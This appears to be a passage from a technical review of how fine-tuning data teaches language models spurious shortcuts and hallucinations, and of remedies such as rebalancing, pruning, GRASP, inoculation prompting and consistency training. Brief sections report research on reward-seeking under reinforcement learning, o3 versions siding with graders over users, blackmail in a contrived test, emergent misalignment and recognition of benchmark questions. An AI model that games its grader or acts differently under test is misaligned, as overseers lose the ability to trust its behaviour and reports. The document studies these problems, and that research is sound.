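4. The system looks at examples that contain the cue but have a different label, and checks whether the trained model chooses the linked label too often.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the right label. The code from step 1 confirms that the cue has gone, and a second language model checks the label.
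6. The trained model counts as using the cue if the edits lower its probability for the linked label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after repairs and merging. The system then tested the ten that ranked highest for strength, frequency and precision. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the cue.

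| Cue | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
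| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | No | No |

UNMASK thus rediscovered the shared-words and negation cues without anyone naming them. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as a sign that models don't necessarily use a link in the data, even a strong one. The evidence for this is weak because the row comes from only 27 edited examples. They calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, and the average fall was nearly as large as for negation.

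They also ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, where the strongest patterns were words such as "superb" and "terrible". They had enough examples to test 13 of these patterns and found that BERT used none of them as shortcuts. Removing particular words while keeping the sentiment hardly changed the model's probabilities. This supports Eisenstein's view that a link between a word and a label can be legitimate. It doesn't fully answer Gardner and colleagues, because a model that treated every word of praise as proof of a positive review, whatever the context, could pass the same test.

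In a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, UNMASK found cues that covered six of the eight identity groups known to affect such classifiers, without access to the group labels. A simpler method that ranked single words found only insults.

The dataset closest to chatbot training was RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses. In its factuality questions, headings in a response correlated with whether it was preferred. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals always received the same verdict. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any model used these correlations in the data.

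The method is cheap and fairly reliable within its scope. One full run for MultiNLI cost about $10, and a human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 edited examples had kept their correct label. The main limit is that every cue must be written as a line of code, so the method can't find shortcuts based on topic or style. An edit that removes one cue may also change others.

### Does a test on other datasets reveal shortcuts?

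Developers who don't know which cues to look for often test a model on a dataset from a different source, hoping that any shortcut will fail there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether this works for models that answer questions by finding the answer in a passage. They used popular models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for the task, and some models of their own.

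They measured each model's reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they compared accuracy on SQuAD questions that it could solve with accuracy on questions that it couldn't. They then ranked the models by reliance on shortcuts and by accuracy on each of several datasets, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

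A τ of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Test dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD's own test questions | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

About 90% of the pairs were in the same order with TriviaQA, but only about 55% were with NaturalQuestions, barely better than chance. Two of the five outside datasets were much worse guides than ordinary test questions from the training source. Even a high τ doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked model is the most robust. A developer who picked the model that scored best on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could end up with one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the most robust model.

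A good result on an outside dataset is reassuring only if the suspected cue is absent there or points the other way, because datasets can share cues. When Štefánik and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA and SearchQA, the models relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. Natural language inference datasets can also share cues. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019), a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI could partly predict the labels in SICK, scoring 0.625 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On JOCI, it was close to chance.

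### Detecting the false answer itself

A hallucination detector doesn't look for the cue. It gives each answer a score for how suspicious it is, usually based on signs of doubt in the model. Wang and colleagues tested several:

- **Perplexity** is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each of the N tokens in its answer. It is 1 if the model was certain of every token and 2 if it gave each one a probability of one half.
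- **Entropy** is −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability, 0.33 for a 90–10 split between two tokens and 0.69 for an even split. A variant computes it over a short stretch of text.
- **Self-consistency** is the share of repeated answers that agree with the most common one. An answer that appears in seven of ten attempts scores 0.7.
- **Self-confidence** is the model's own rating of its certainty, here from 1 to 5.
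- **A linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to separate true answers from false ones.

They also tested a score computed from the model's attention patterns.

Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true answer. If two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4 and three true answers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the hallucination has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

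For the surname data, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the training set and changed their middle names to create 2,000 people who were not in it. They asked the model where each person was born, and the detectors had to separate its answers about people in the training set from those about the invented people. The detectors' AUROC fell as the link between surname and city grew stronger, and most of them performed poorly at ρ = 0.9.

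Suppose there are 100 possible cities, each a single token. Without the surname cue, a calibrated model must spread its guess about an unfamiliar person evenly over all of them, so the perplexity of its answer is 100. With ρ = 0.9, it can give the city associated with the surname a probability of 90%, which lowers the perplexity to 1.1. A remembered fact with a probability of 99% has a perplexity of 1.01. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even this small gap would be enough to separate guesses from remembered facts if it were the same for everyone. In practice, a model remembers some people better than others, and that variation can easily hide the gap.

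Strangers who differ from a real person only by a middle name make the test unusually hard, but the detectors also got worse as ρ rose when the strangers were random new people. Wang and colleagues found this with SmolLM2, the open model they had trained further on the biographies. The detectors also got worse when the cue was the wording of the question. Perplexity's AUROC was almost 1 without that cue and dropped sharply as the cue strengthened.

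The failure of the probes is more surprising, since they don't depend on the model's stated confidence. The model might have represented remembering a person and guessing a city from a surname in clearly different ways. The falling scores suggest that when the cue is strong, any such difference is at least hard for a simple classifier to find.

### Confident errors on real questions

For the released models, Wang and colleagues grouped SimpleQA questions by how closely Wikipedia connects the things named in the question with those in the model's answer. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity:

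J = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and sorted the questions into five groups by J. They ran the full set of detectors on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, which they could access only through the companies' interfaces, they used self-confidence and self-consistency.

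As J increased, both measures rose and the detectors on the open models became steadily less accurate. In the group with the highest J, most of these detectors were barely better than guessing.

In one example, the model was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The similarity between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times that for the right one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the link between the profession and the society overrode the specific fact.

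The measure is only a proxy for cue strength, and it also rises when two things are truly related. Adve's name appears more often with the Association for Computing Machinery than with the American Academy, which could reflect a real connection. If answers with a high J are more often correct, higher confidence in them is justified. That wouldn't explain the fall in AUROC, which doesn't depend on how many answers are correct. But wrong answers with a high J are likely to be near misses, such as a society the person really belongs to, and those may be hard to detect with or without a spurious correlation.

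For every question, a better proxy would compare the wrong answer's similarity with the right answer's, as in the Adve example. Even then, the associations would come mainly from pre-training. The SimpleQA results are consistent with the surname experiment, but they don't show that fine-tuning data made these errors harder to detect.

### What gets past each method

Tülu 3's false denials could have escaped all of these methods. Counting words would have revealed the link between denials and questions about inventions only if someone had marked which responses were denials, and a language model asked to propose cues might also have missed the link. Test questions from the same source would have contained the same link and hidden the shortcut. If the model was confident in its denials, as the theory predicts for a strong cue, a detector based on the model's uncertainty would have caught few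 of them.

Repeating a question doesn't expose a shortcut if the question still contains the cue. Claude Haiku 4.5 always answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?", which would get a perfect self-consistency score despite being wrong. Comparing its answers across different wordings would have exposed that error. This comparison can't expose a shortcut based on surnames, because changing the surname makes the question about a different person.

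## Trials of changes to the training data

Once developers know which cue misleads a model, they can change the training examples it came from. Murray and colleagues tried this on Tülu 3's false denials, training a series of models with different numbers of questions about false and true inventions. Removing questions about false inventions or adding questions about true ones made the models deny fewer true inventions. Every model still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, as the developers had wanted.

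Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot, the dataset that contains the denials, also lowered the background rate of false denials. A general tendency to contradict users had apparently added to the specific habit. But dropping the whole dataset would also remove its training against flattery and false premises, so balancing the invention questions is the less harmful fix. These trials did not include the full reinforcement learning that Tülu 3 went through, which might change the rates.

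Murray and colleagues ran a similar trial on the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 adds to two-part maths problems. They trained models on varying numbers of examples with the phrase and with the phrase deleted. Models used the phrase less often when more of their examples lacked it, and a model that had never seen it in fine-tuning never used it. The models' use of the phrase therefore came from fine-tuning and varied with the mix of examples, so even partial balancing should help.

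Developers can also make counterexamples by editing the data they have. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced this method in 2020, asking crowd workers to change film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change the correct label. Classifiers trained only on the original texts did worse on the edited ones, and training on both helped. In the invented training set about capitals and spiders, the method would change "Is it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" to "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?", with the answer "Yes".

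Later results were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman found that models trained on SNLI with edited examples added generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He partly attributed this to a lack of variety in the edits. If editors mostly reverse a review's sentiment by swapping adjectives, a model can learn to rely on adjectives and neglect other features that matter, such as negation.

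### How many counterexamples it takes

Suppose a cue appears in 500 examples and its usual answer is right in 450 of them, or 90%. To bring this down to 50%, a developer can add 400 counterexamples, so that the cue is right in 450 of 900 examples, or remove 400 examples that fit the cue, leaving 50 of 100. In general, if a cue appears in n examples, moving its agreement from p down to q takes

examples to add = n(p − q)/q

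examples to remove = n(p − q)/(1 − q)

Removal requires no new writing, but here it throws away 80% of the examples that contain the cue, along with anything else they taught.

A target of 50% makes sense for a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. With more possible answers, a useless cue would predict the right answer less often. The two methods also differ greatly in cost.

| Equally likely answers | Agreement of a useless cue | Counterexamples to add | Examples to remove |
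|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 25% | 1,300 | 433 |
| 100 | 1% | 44,500 | About 450 |

Adding counterexamples suits cases where a model chooses between two behaviours, such as accepting or denying a claim. It is impractical for a link between a surname and one of 100 cities, where a developer would have to remove almost every example that fits the cue.

Either method works only if the developer knows the cue. Adding 400 more examples from the same source would add about 360 that fit the cue and 40 that don't, and deleting 400 at random would leave about 90 that fit out of 100. In both cases, about 90% of the examples would still fit the cue.

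Lowering a hint's accuracy only to 50% can fail badly when there are four options, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, supposedly from another person, that was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 training steps, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

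Soubki and colleagues explain such changes with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a behaviour that one can recognise from the response alone, each training step changes its frequency by

change in frequency = Cov(ω, s)

where s is 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that response's probability. Suppose a quarter of responses follow the hint, and a step multiplies their probability by 1.3 and that of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.25 × 1.3 − 0.25 = 0.075, so the share that follows the hint rises from 25% to 32.5%. Estimates from this formula closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured.

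The reward did not depend on the hint, but a hint that is right half the time is more accurate than a random guess among four options. A model too weak to do the arithmetic reliably therefore gets more reward by always following the hint than by following it half the time. Supervised fine-tuning would probably have produced a model that followed the hint at a rate closer to the proportion in the data, as it did with "I hope it is correct". A cue that looks half-balanced in the data can therefore do much more harm if reinforcement learning follows.

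### Pruning similar examples

Pruning by similarity is meant to work without anyone having to identify a cue. In *KSHSeek*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that similar passages in unrelated datasets can mislead a model even if every passage is correct. For example, they attribute chatbots' mistaken claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 to training text about software versions and book sections, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

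They combined four sets of questions with supporting passages, on science, finance, basketball and general trivia, about 47,000 rows in all. Their pruning algorithm works as follows:

1. For each row in one dataset, it finds the 50 most similar rows in each of the others. It uses two measures, the share of words that two rows have in common and a score that gives rarer words more weight.
2. It lists the rows that occur most often among these neighbours, and the rows with the highest similarity scores.
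3. It marks part of each list for deletion, taking more from the list of frequent neighbours.
4. It repeats this for the other datasets and deletes all the marked rows.

For the science test, the researchers kept all the science questions and deleted 189 rows from the other three sets, about 0.4% of the total. In the largest model they fine-tuned, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, this reduced what they call knowledge-shortcut hallucinations by 6.5%. It had little effect on the 124-million-parameter version. The larger model's answers did not get worse. Their word overlap with the correct answers went from 0.622 to 0.625, and a measure of similarity in meaning rose from 0.76 to 0.80.

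The 6.5% is hard to interpret because of how these hallucinations were counted. An answer counts if it differs from the model's other answers to the same question and contains a word that appears in similar rows from the other datasets but not in the passage or question. In one case, the right answer was "accessory organs" and the model wrote "adrenal and pancreatic gland". That counted because "gland" appeared in similar trivia questions, which is weak evidence that those questions caused the mistake. The pruning targets the kind of rows that the count relies on, so the two are not independent. The count also misses any shortcut that produces the same wrong answer every time, as one would expect a strong cue to do.

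The method also risks deleting useful examples. Two nearly identical questions with different correct answers teach a model to attend to the difference, and an algorithm based only on similarity could delete one of them. The method saves labour because nobody has to identify a cue. Comparing every row with every other is practical for fine-tuning sets, though Wang, Liu and colleagues consider it less suitable for the far larger sets used in pre-training.

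### Why bad behaviour can survive filtering

A developer can also start from the behaviour and delete the examples that seem to teach it. In 2026 a group of researchers tried this on OLMo 3, an open model from Ai2, and it mostly failed. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its usual fine-tuning data, and chose several behaviours that became more common, such as telling users that their feelings are valid or presenting both sides of an issue. They scored every example for its contribution to each behaviour, using methods that ranged from an AI judge that read the text to an estimate of the example's effect on the trained weights. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again.

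For most of the behaviours, removing the highest-scoring examples generally worked no better than removing the same number at random. Refusing requests was the main exception. The scoring methods did better when the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on that mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 random examples lowered this to 13.9%. Removing the 6,000 that the AI judge scored highest, which included 97% of the bad examples, lowered it to zero.

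The ordinary data may have contained no such small group. Many of the behaviours also appeared in models fine-tuned on coding problems alone. The researchers' best guess is that OLMo 3 had already learned these behaviours in an earlier stage of training, which included Tülu 3's data, and that almost any fine-tuning makes it act like an assistant. They also removed the bold formatting from training examples, but the model used bold in as many answers as before. That result is less certain, because a reader's quick replication with Claude had a different starting rate and found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce its use.

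Google DeepMind examined the same problem with a behaviour closer to hallucination. Its model Gemini 3 Flash sometimes expresses doubt that the year is 2026, even when summarising documents from that year. Researchers took the model as it was before supervised fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. The trained model showed the date confusion when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the responses were OLMo's originals, written by two other companies' models. The prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the responses.

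They then looked at the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's responses to these prompts and OLMo's to the rest was enough to produce the confusion. Using OLMo's responses to the date prompts and Gemini's to the rest prevented it. But dropping the date prompts and keeping Gemini's responses to the others hardly changed the confusion. The results were the same for a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, where the decisive prompts were 540 that involved role play.

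Google DeepMind considers seven explanations for failures of this kind. The remaining examples may contain milder forms of the behaviour that a filter misses, or the model may infer from them what sort of assistant it is and derive the rest of its behaviour from that. The data may also not show how to behave in the test situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training. "Subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by another model with the same initial weights, now looks unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not share initial weights. The researchers still could not identify which of the remaining examples passed on the date confusion.

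The result probably differed from that for Tülu 3's false denials because of the data left after the removal. Few of Tülu 3's other examples would have taught it to deny that Franklin invented the lightning rod, and it had already learned the right answer in pre-training, although the rest of CoCoNot still sustained some of the false denials. In Google DeepMind's trial, every remaining response came from a model that had the date confusion itself, and nothing in the data showed the right behaviour on date prompts.

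Replacing a response works better than deleting the prompt because it provides a counterexample, in which the same kind of prompt is paired with a different behaviour. Counterexamples can also come from rewriting radiology reports to remove comparisons with absent scans, relabelling unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", or mixing in unanswerable problems. However, the surname experiments show that a strong cue can undermine training to abstain.

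Replacing responses requires somebody to write better ones or find a model that lacks the fault. Checking the result requires retraining, which in the OLMo 3 study took more time and money than all the methods for scoring examples.

### More varied prompts

Varying the wording of prompts should weaken a cue even if nobody has identified it, as long as the variation breaks the cue's link with the answer. The surname experiments support this indirectly, because the models invented more answers about unknown people as the wording of questions about them became less varied.

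Varying the wording can remove a spurious cue only if true and false claims use the same openings. If a developer rewrote some of the false claims in the invented training set to begin with "Is it correct that" or "Is it right that", but left the true claims alone, the model would have three cues for "No" instead of one. Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown people damaged recall most on questions worded like the training questions, so more varied questions about unknown people might also damage recall more widely.

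In reinforcement learning, variety may favour a different kind of shortcut. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), give a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader wants and aims for that.

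A simpler model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. On a given task,

expected reward = pa + (1 − p)b

where p is the probability that the model reasons about the reward, a is its average reward when it does, and b its average reward when it doesn't. As long as a is larger than b, training increases p. Training also improves the ordinary skills behind b, and on a single task these may catch up while p is still tiny, which ends the growth. Now suppose there are many tasks, and that skills learned on one are of little use on another, whereas the habit of reasoning about the reward carries over to all of them. Every task then increases p, and reward-seeking can win even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it was, the more tasks this takes.

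If graders reward confident guesses, a reward-seeking model would tend to make them. Training on varied tasks might then remove many narrow cues while strengthening a general habit of answering without knowledge. This prediction assumes that reward-seeking earns more reward at the start of training and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. Either assumption could fail for a real model.

The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that the grader would reward one thing while users or developers wanted another, and found that versions from later in training sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat this with OLMo 3, which compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Comparing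 stages of a single training run cannot show whether more varied tasks would have changed the outcome.

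## Trials of changes to the training procedure

A developer who can't find or replace the misleading examples can keep the data and change how the model learns from them. Switching among SFT, DPO and KTO, all standard methods, offers little protection, since each gave mixed results on planted patterns. Researchers have also tried changing the loss, the gradients, the training prompts and the amount of text given to the model at each step.

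### Giving most weight to the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rule that works for 90% of examples can win even if it fails badly on the rest. In 2020 Shiori Sagawa and three colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group of examples is doing worst:

minimise over the weights: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

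The developer defines the groups by cue and answer, so that counterexamples form separate groups. Suppose a cue points to the right one of two answers 90% of the time and the prompt contains no task evidence. A model that follows the cue with 90% confidence has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11 on examples that fit the cue and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 on counterexamples, an average of 0.33. A model that gives both answers even odds has a loss of 0.69 on every example. Ordinary training favors the first model because its average loss is lower, while group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, favors the second, whose even odds reflect the lack of task evidence.

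The method requires someone to know the cue and label every example with its group. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for seeking a different method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids the need for group labels in the training data by training one model, then training a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. That works for classifiers, but there is no equally simple way to test whether a chatbot's free-form response is wrong.

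Reweighting also can't help if a group is empty. The invented training set about capitals and spiders, for example, contains no counterexamples to weight. Reweighting doesn't help much once a large model has memorised every example, as the largest hair-colour networks did, because the loss is then near zero for every group.

### Staying close to an earlier version of the model

Kaplan and colleagues, who traced lost facts to interference from similar new ones, tested two ways to prevent the loss, neither of which requires knowledge of a cue.

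Self-distillation penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, called the teacher. The loss is

L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_distill = τ² × the average over tokens of KL(p_teacher ‖ p_model)

L_task is the usual fine-tuning loss. The KL divergence, Σ p_teacher log(p_teacher/p_model), is zero when the teacher and the model being trained give every next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty, and the temperature τ sharpens or flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. In the main trial, λ was 1 and τ was 0.5. The teacher was the model after one training pass through questions whose answers it already knew, so it had learned the question format but no new facts.

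The other method updates only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freezes the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The table compares the results for Qwen 2.5-1.5B. The last column covers known facts that were not in the training data.

| Training | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all layers | 95% | 99% | 78% |
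| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 95% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of standard | Not given | 91% |
| Standard, without the new facts | None to learn | 100% | 96% |

Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2 and still taught the model the new facts. Attention-only training protected the known facts because the model hardly learned the new ones, so it suits developers who only want to change the style or format of answers. Methods that restrict changes to the weights instead of the output, including LoRA at several ranks, left accuracy on the other known facts between 78% and 84%.

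Both methods also reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts when the model was trained on Alpaca, the ordinary instruction dataset. Accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The difference between the two methods amounts to about two of the 229 factual questions, so they protected facts about equally well. An AI judge preferred the self-distilled model's responses 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the standard model, 47.2% for the attention-only model and 38.8% for the model before fine-tuning.

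These trials counted wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, so they are among the few tests of a remedy that measured hallucination directly. But Kaplan and colleagues report no test with a planted cue, and there are reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to that case. Networks tend to learn simple features first, so a teacher that has already made one pass through biased data may have picked up the cue, and the penalty would then help to preserve it. Attention-only training still updates the layers where Ghosal and colleagues' analysis locates the shortcut of ignoring a question's subject. Neither trial covers questions the model could never answer, where a cue has the least competition.

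### Blocking the strongest change

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to remove a spurious factor without anyone naming it. Their method, GRASP, assumes that each training example pushes the weights in two ways, one that teaches the task and one that teaches the spurious factor. It makes three further assumptions:

1. The spurious push has the same direction in every example and varies only in size.
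2. The task is complex, so its push is spread over many directions.
3. The spurious push is much stronger than the task's, because the pretrained model had no reason to expect the spurious factor to accompany the task. They summarise this as "spurious means surprising".

If all three hold, the largest single component of the weight change should be the spurious one. GRASP first fine-tunes the model with LoRA in the normal way. For each weight matrix it finds the pair of unit vectors, u and v, that account for most of the change, then discards the fine-tuned weights. It trains again from the original model, this time subtracting from each gradient g the part that lies along that direction:

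g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

This stops the model from learning anything more along that direction but keeps what pre-training stored there. Deleting the direction could remove knowledge that the task needs.

A theorem says how well the method finds the right direction. Let s be the average strength of the spurious push, m the strength of the task's average push and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match,

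match ≥ 1 − 2m/(s√r) − a term that vanishes as the dataset grows

If the spurious push is four times as strong as the task's push and the task is spread over 25 directions, the match is at least 1 − 2/(4 × 5) = 0.9 in a large dataset. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task is spread over four directions, the bound is zero, so it is uninformative.

The trials used datasets that plausibly meet the assumptions. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, a side effect known as emergent misalignment. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with none after GRASP. The share of insecure code, the intended task, was 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 92.3% after GRASP. With a version that found the direction from labelled examples, misalignment rose from 0.6% after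 one training pass to 3.3% after two.

In another trial, a small Qwen model was trained on conversations that gave subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP lowered misalignment on general questions from 2.7% to 0.5% but did not correct the false medical advice. The score for how closely the model's medical answers matched the bad advice in the training data stayed the same, which counted as a success in this trial because giving such advice was the task.

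The third dataset came from real Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning reply on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it only to 0.397. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered the score for the financial content of the model's answers, from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

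Surprise is an unreliable sign of a spurious correlation. A developer may want to teach a model something surprising, such as saying "I don't know". Every example that contains the phrase probably pushes the model in much the same direction, against a strong habit of answering, so GRASP could remove the learned abstention and leave the model guessing. A spurious link may also be unsurprising. If pre-training has already linked a profession to a well-known society, fine-tuning data that repeat the link will produce only small gradients.

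A cue may also be too rare or too selective for the method to work. About 250 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 prompts (0.03%) taught it to deny inventions, and a push from so few examples is unlikely to dominate the total. In the invented training set, the cue pushes towards "No" when it is present and towards "Yes" when it is absent, which does not look like one constant push on every example. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider it a strength that the guarantee no longer holds when the assumptions fail, but the algorithm still blocks the largest direction, whatever it is. They suggest inspecting that direction first and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it, which brings back some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

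### Accounting for a trait in advance

Developers who can name the unwanted behaviour can use a method that takes less work, called inoculation prompting, which two research teams proposed in 2025. They ask for the behaviour in the training prompts and leave out the request when the model is in use. In the invented training set, every prompt could begin with an instruction to answer "No" to any question that opens with "Is it true that".

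The instruction works because a model learns less from answers to which it already assigns a high probability. If the instruction raises the probability of "No" from 50% to 90%, each example's effect on the weights falls from 0.5 to 0.1. This suggests that the instruction also reduces how much the model learns about the task and the facts from those examples.

Persona vectors act on the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Each vector is the difference between the model's average activity over responses that show a trait and its average over responses that don't. *Persona Vectors* (2025) built them for several traits, including a tendency to hallucinate. Adding the vector during training has much the same purpose as inoculation, because training teaches a trait less strongly when the model already shows it.

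The hallucination vector can also flag data before training. For each prompt, one measures how much further the training response lies along the vector than the model's own response. A large positive difference suggests that the example will make the model more likely to fabricate. Unlike a word count, this method doesn't require guessing the cue in advance, but it doesn't identify the cue either. It may also miss the problem that Kang and colleagues found, in which true answers to unfamiliar questions teach a model to guess, because the text of such an answer may not look like a fabrication.

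Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat all these methods as ways of removing one term from the reward. Training for reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, has the ideal result

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and the data happen to reward web links by 2 units, responses with links become e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the rest. Reward shaping subtracts a score s for the unwanted concept:

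r′ = r − λs

The increase disappears if λs is also 2 for responses with links. The score can come from a persona vector, a simple classifier trained on the model's activity, or a sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into many separate features.

To find out what needs correcting, researchers compared the features of preferred and rejected responses in Dolci, the public preference data for OLMo 3, and predicted which features DPO would strengthen. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much features changed across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), but only 58% for particular kinds of prompt, many of which each made up only about 0.1% of the data.

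Bhalla and colleagues first tested the remedies on traits, such as overconfidence or constant talk of goblins, that they planted by rewriting the responses to 5% of the prompts. Inoculation, steering with a vector and reward shaping all substantially reduced these traits. The remedies worked less consistently on ordinary data, where DPO on Dolci had made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of their results. Steering towards refusal in the preferred responses made the model less sensitive to the steering vector, as if training had compensated for it. Only reward shaping helped fairly consistently in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

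One of their tests measured fabrication. Training on Dolci had led a Llama model to add links to outside resources when discussing sensitive topics, and inspection showed that nearly all of the links were invented. The failure resembles Tülu 3's made-up program output. The best intervention significantly reduced the number of links, but it did not significantly reduce three other behaviours tied to particular prompts: flattering users who ask about physics, writing questionable fan fiction and recognising which benchmark a question comes from.

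Bhalla and colleagues blame correlations between concepts. Their formula treats each concept as a separate term, but flattery about physics is hard to separate from flattery in general, which the model had learned before DPO. Raising λ barely reduced general flattery, and high values lowered accuracy on other tasks. Training against bold text also reduced tables and emoji. If a cue triggers a behaviour that is useful elsewhere, such as correcting a user, subtracting a score for the whole behaviour could suppress the useful cases too.

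### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training seems like a natural remedy for a shortcut, because a model should give the same answer with or without an irrelevant cue. It does not require anyone to supply the right answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to a prompt containing the cue as it did to the same prompt without it. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activations on the prompt with the cue to match those on the clean prompt. Other methods collect several of the model's responses, select or revise them, and train on the results.

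Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on models with deliberately planted faults. To plant one fault, they trained models on restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mentioned the ambience and negative reviews that did not. The models learned to rate a restaurant by whether the review mentioned its ambience. The test used 4,279 reviews in which only the negative ones mentioned the ambience.

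Across 173 runs, consistency training weakened the shortcut in about half and strengthened it in the rest, so the warning in the paper's title does not hold for this shortcut. The five methods that generate training data changed its strength by less than four points on average. ACT strengthened it by 9.5 points and BCT weakened it by 13.2, but with 20 runs each, neither result was statistically significant.

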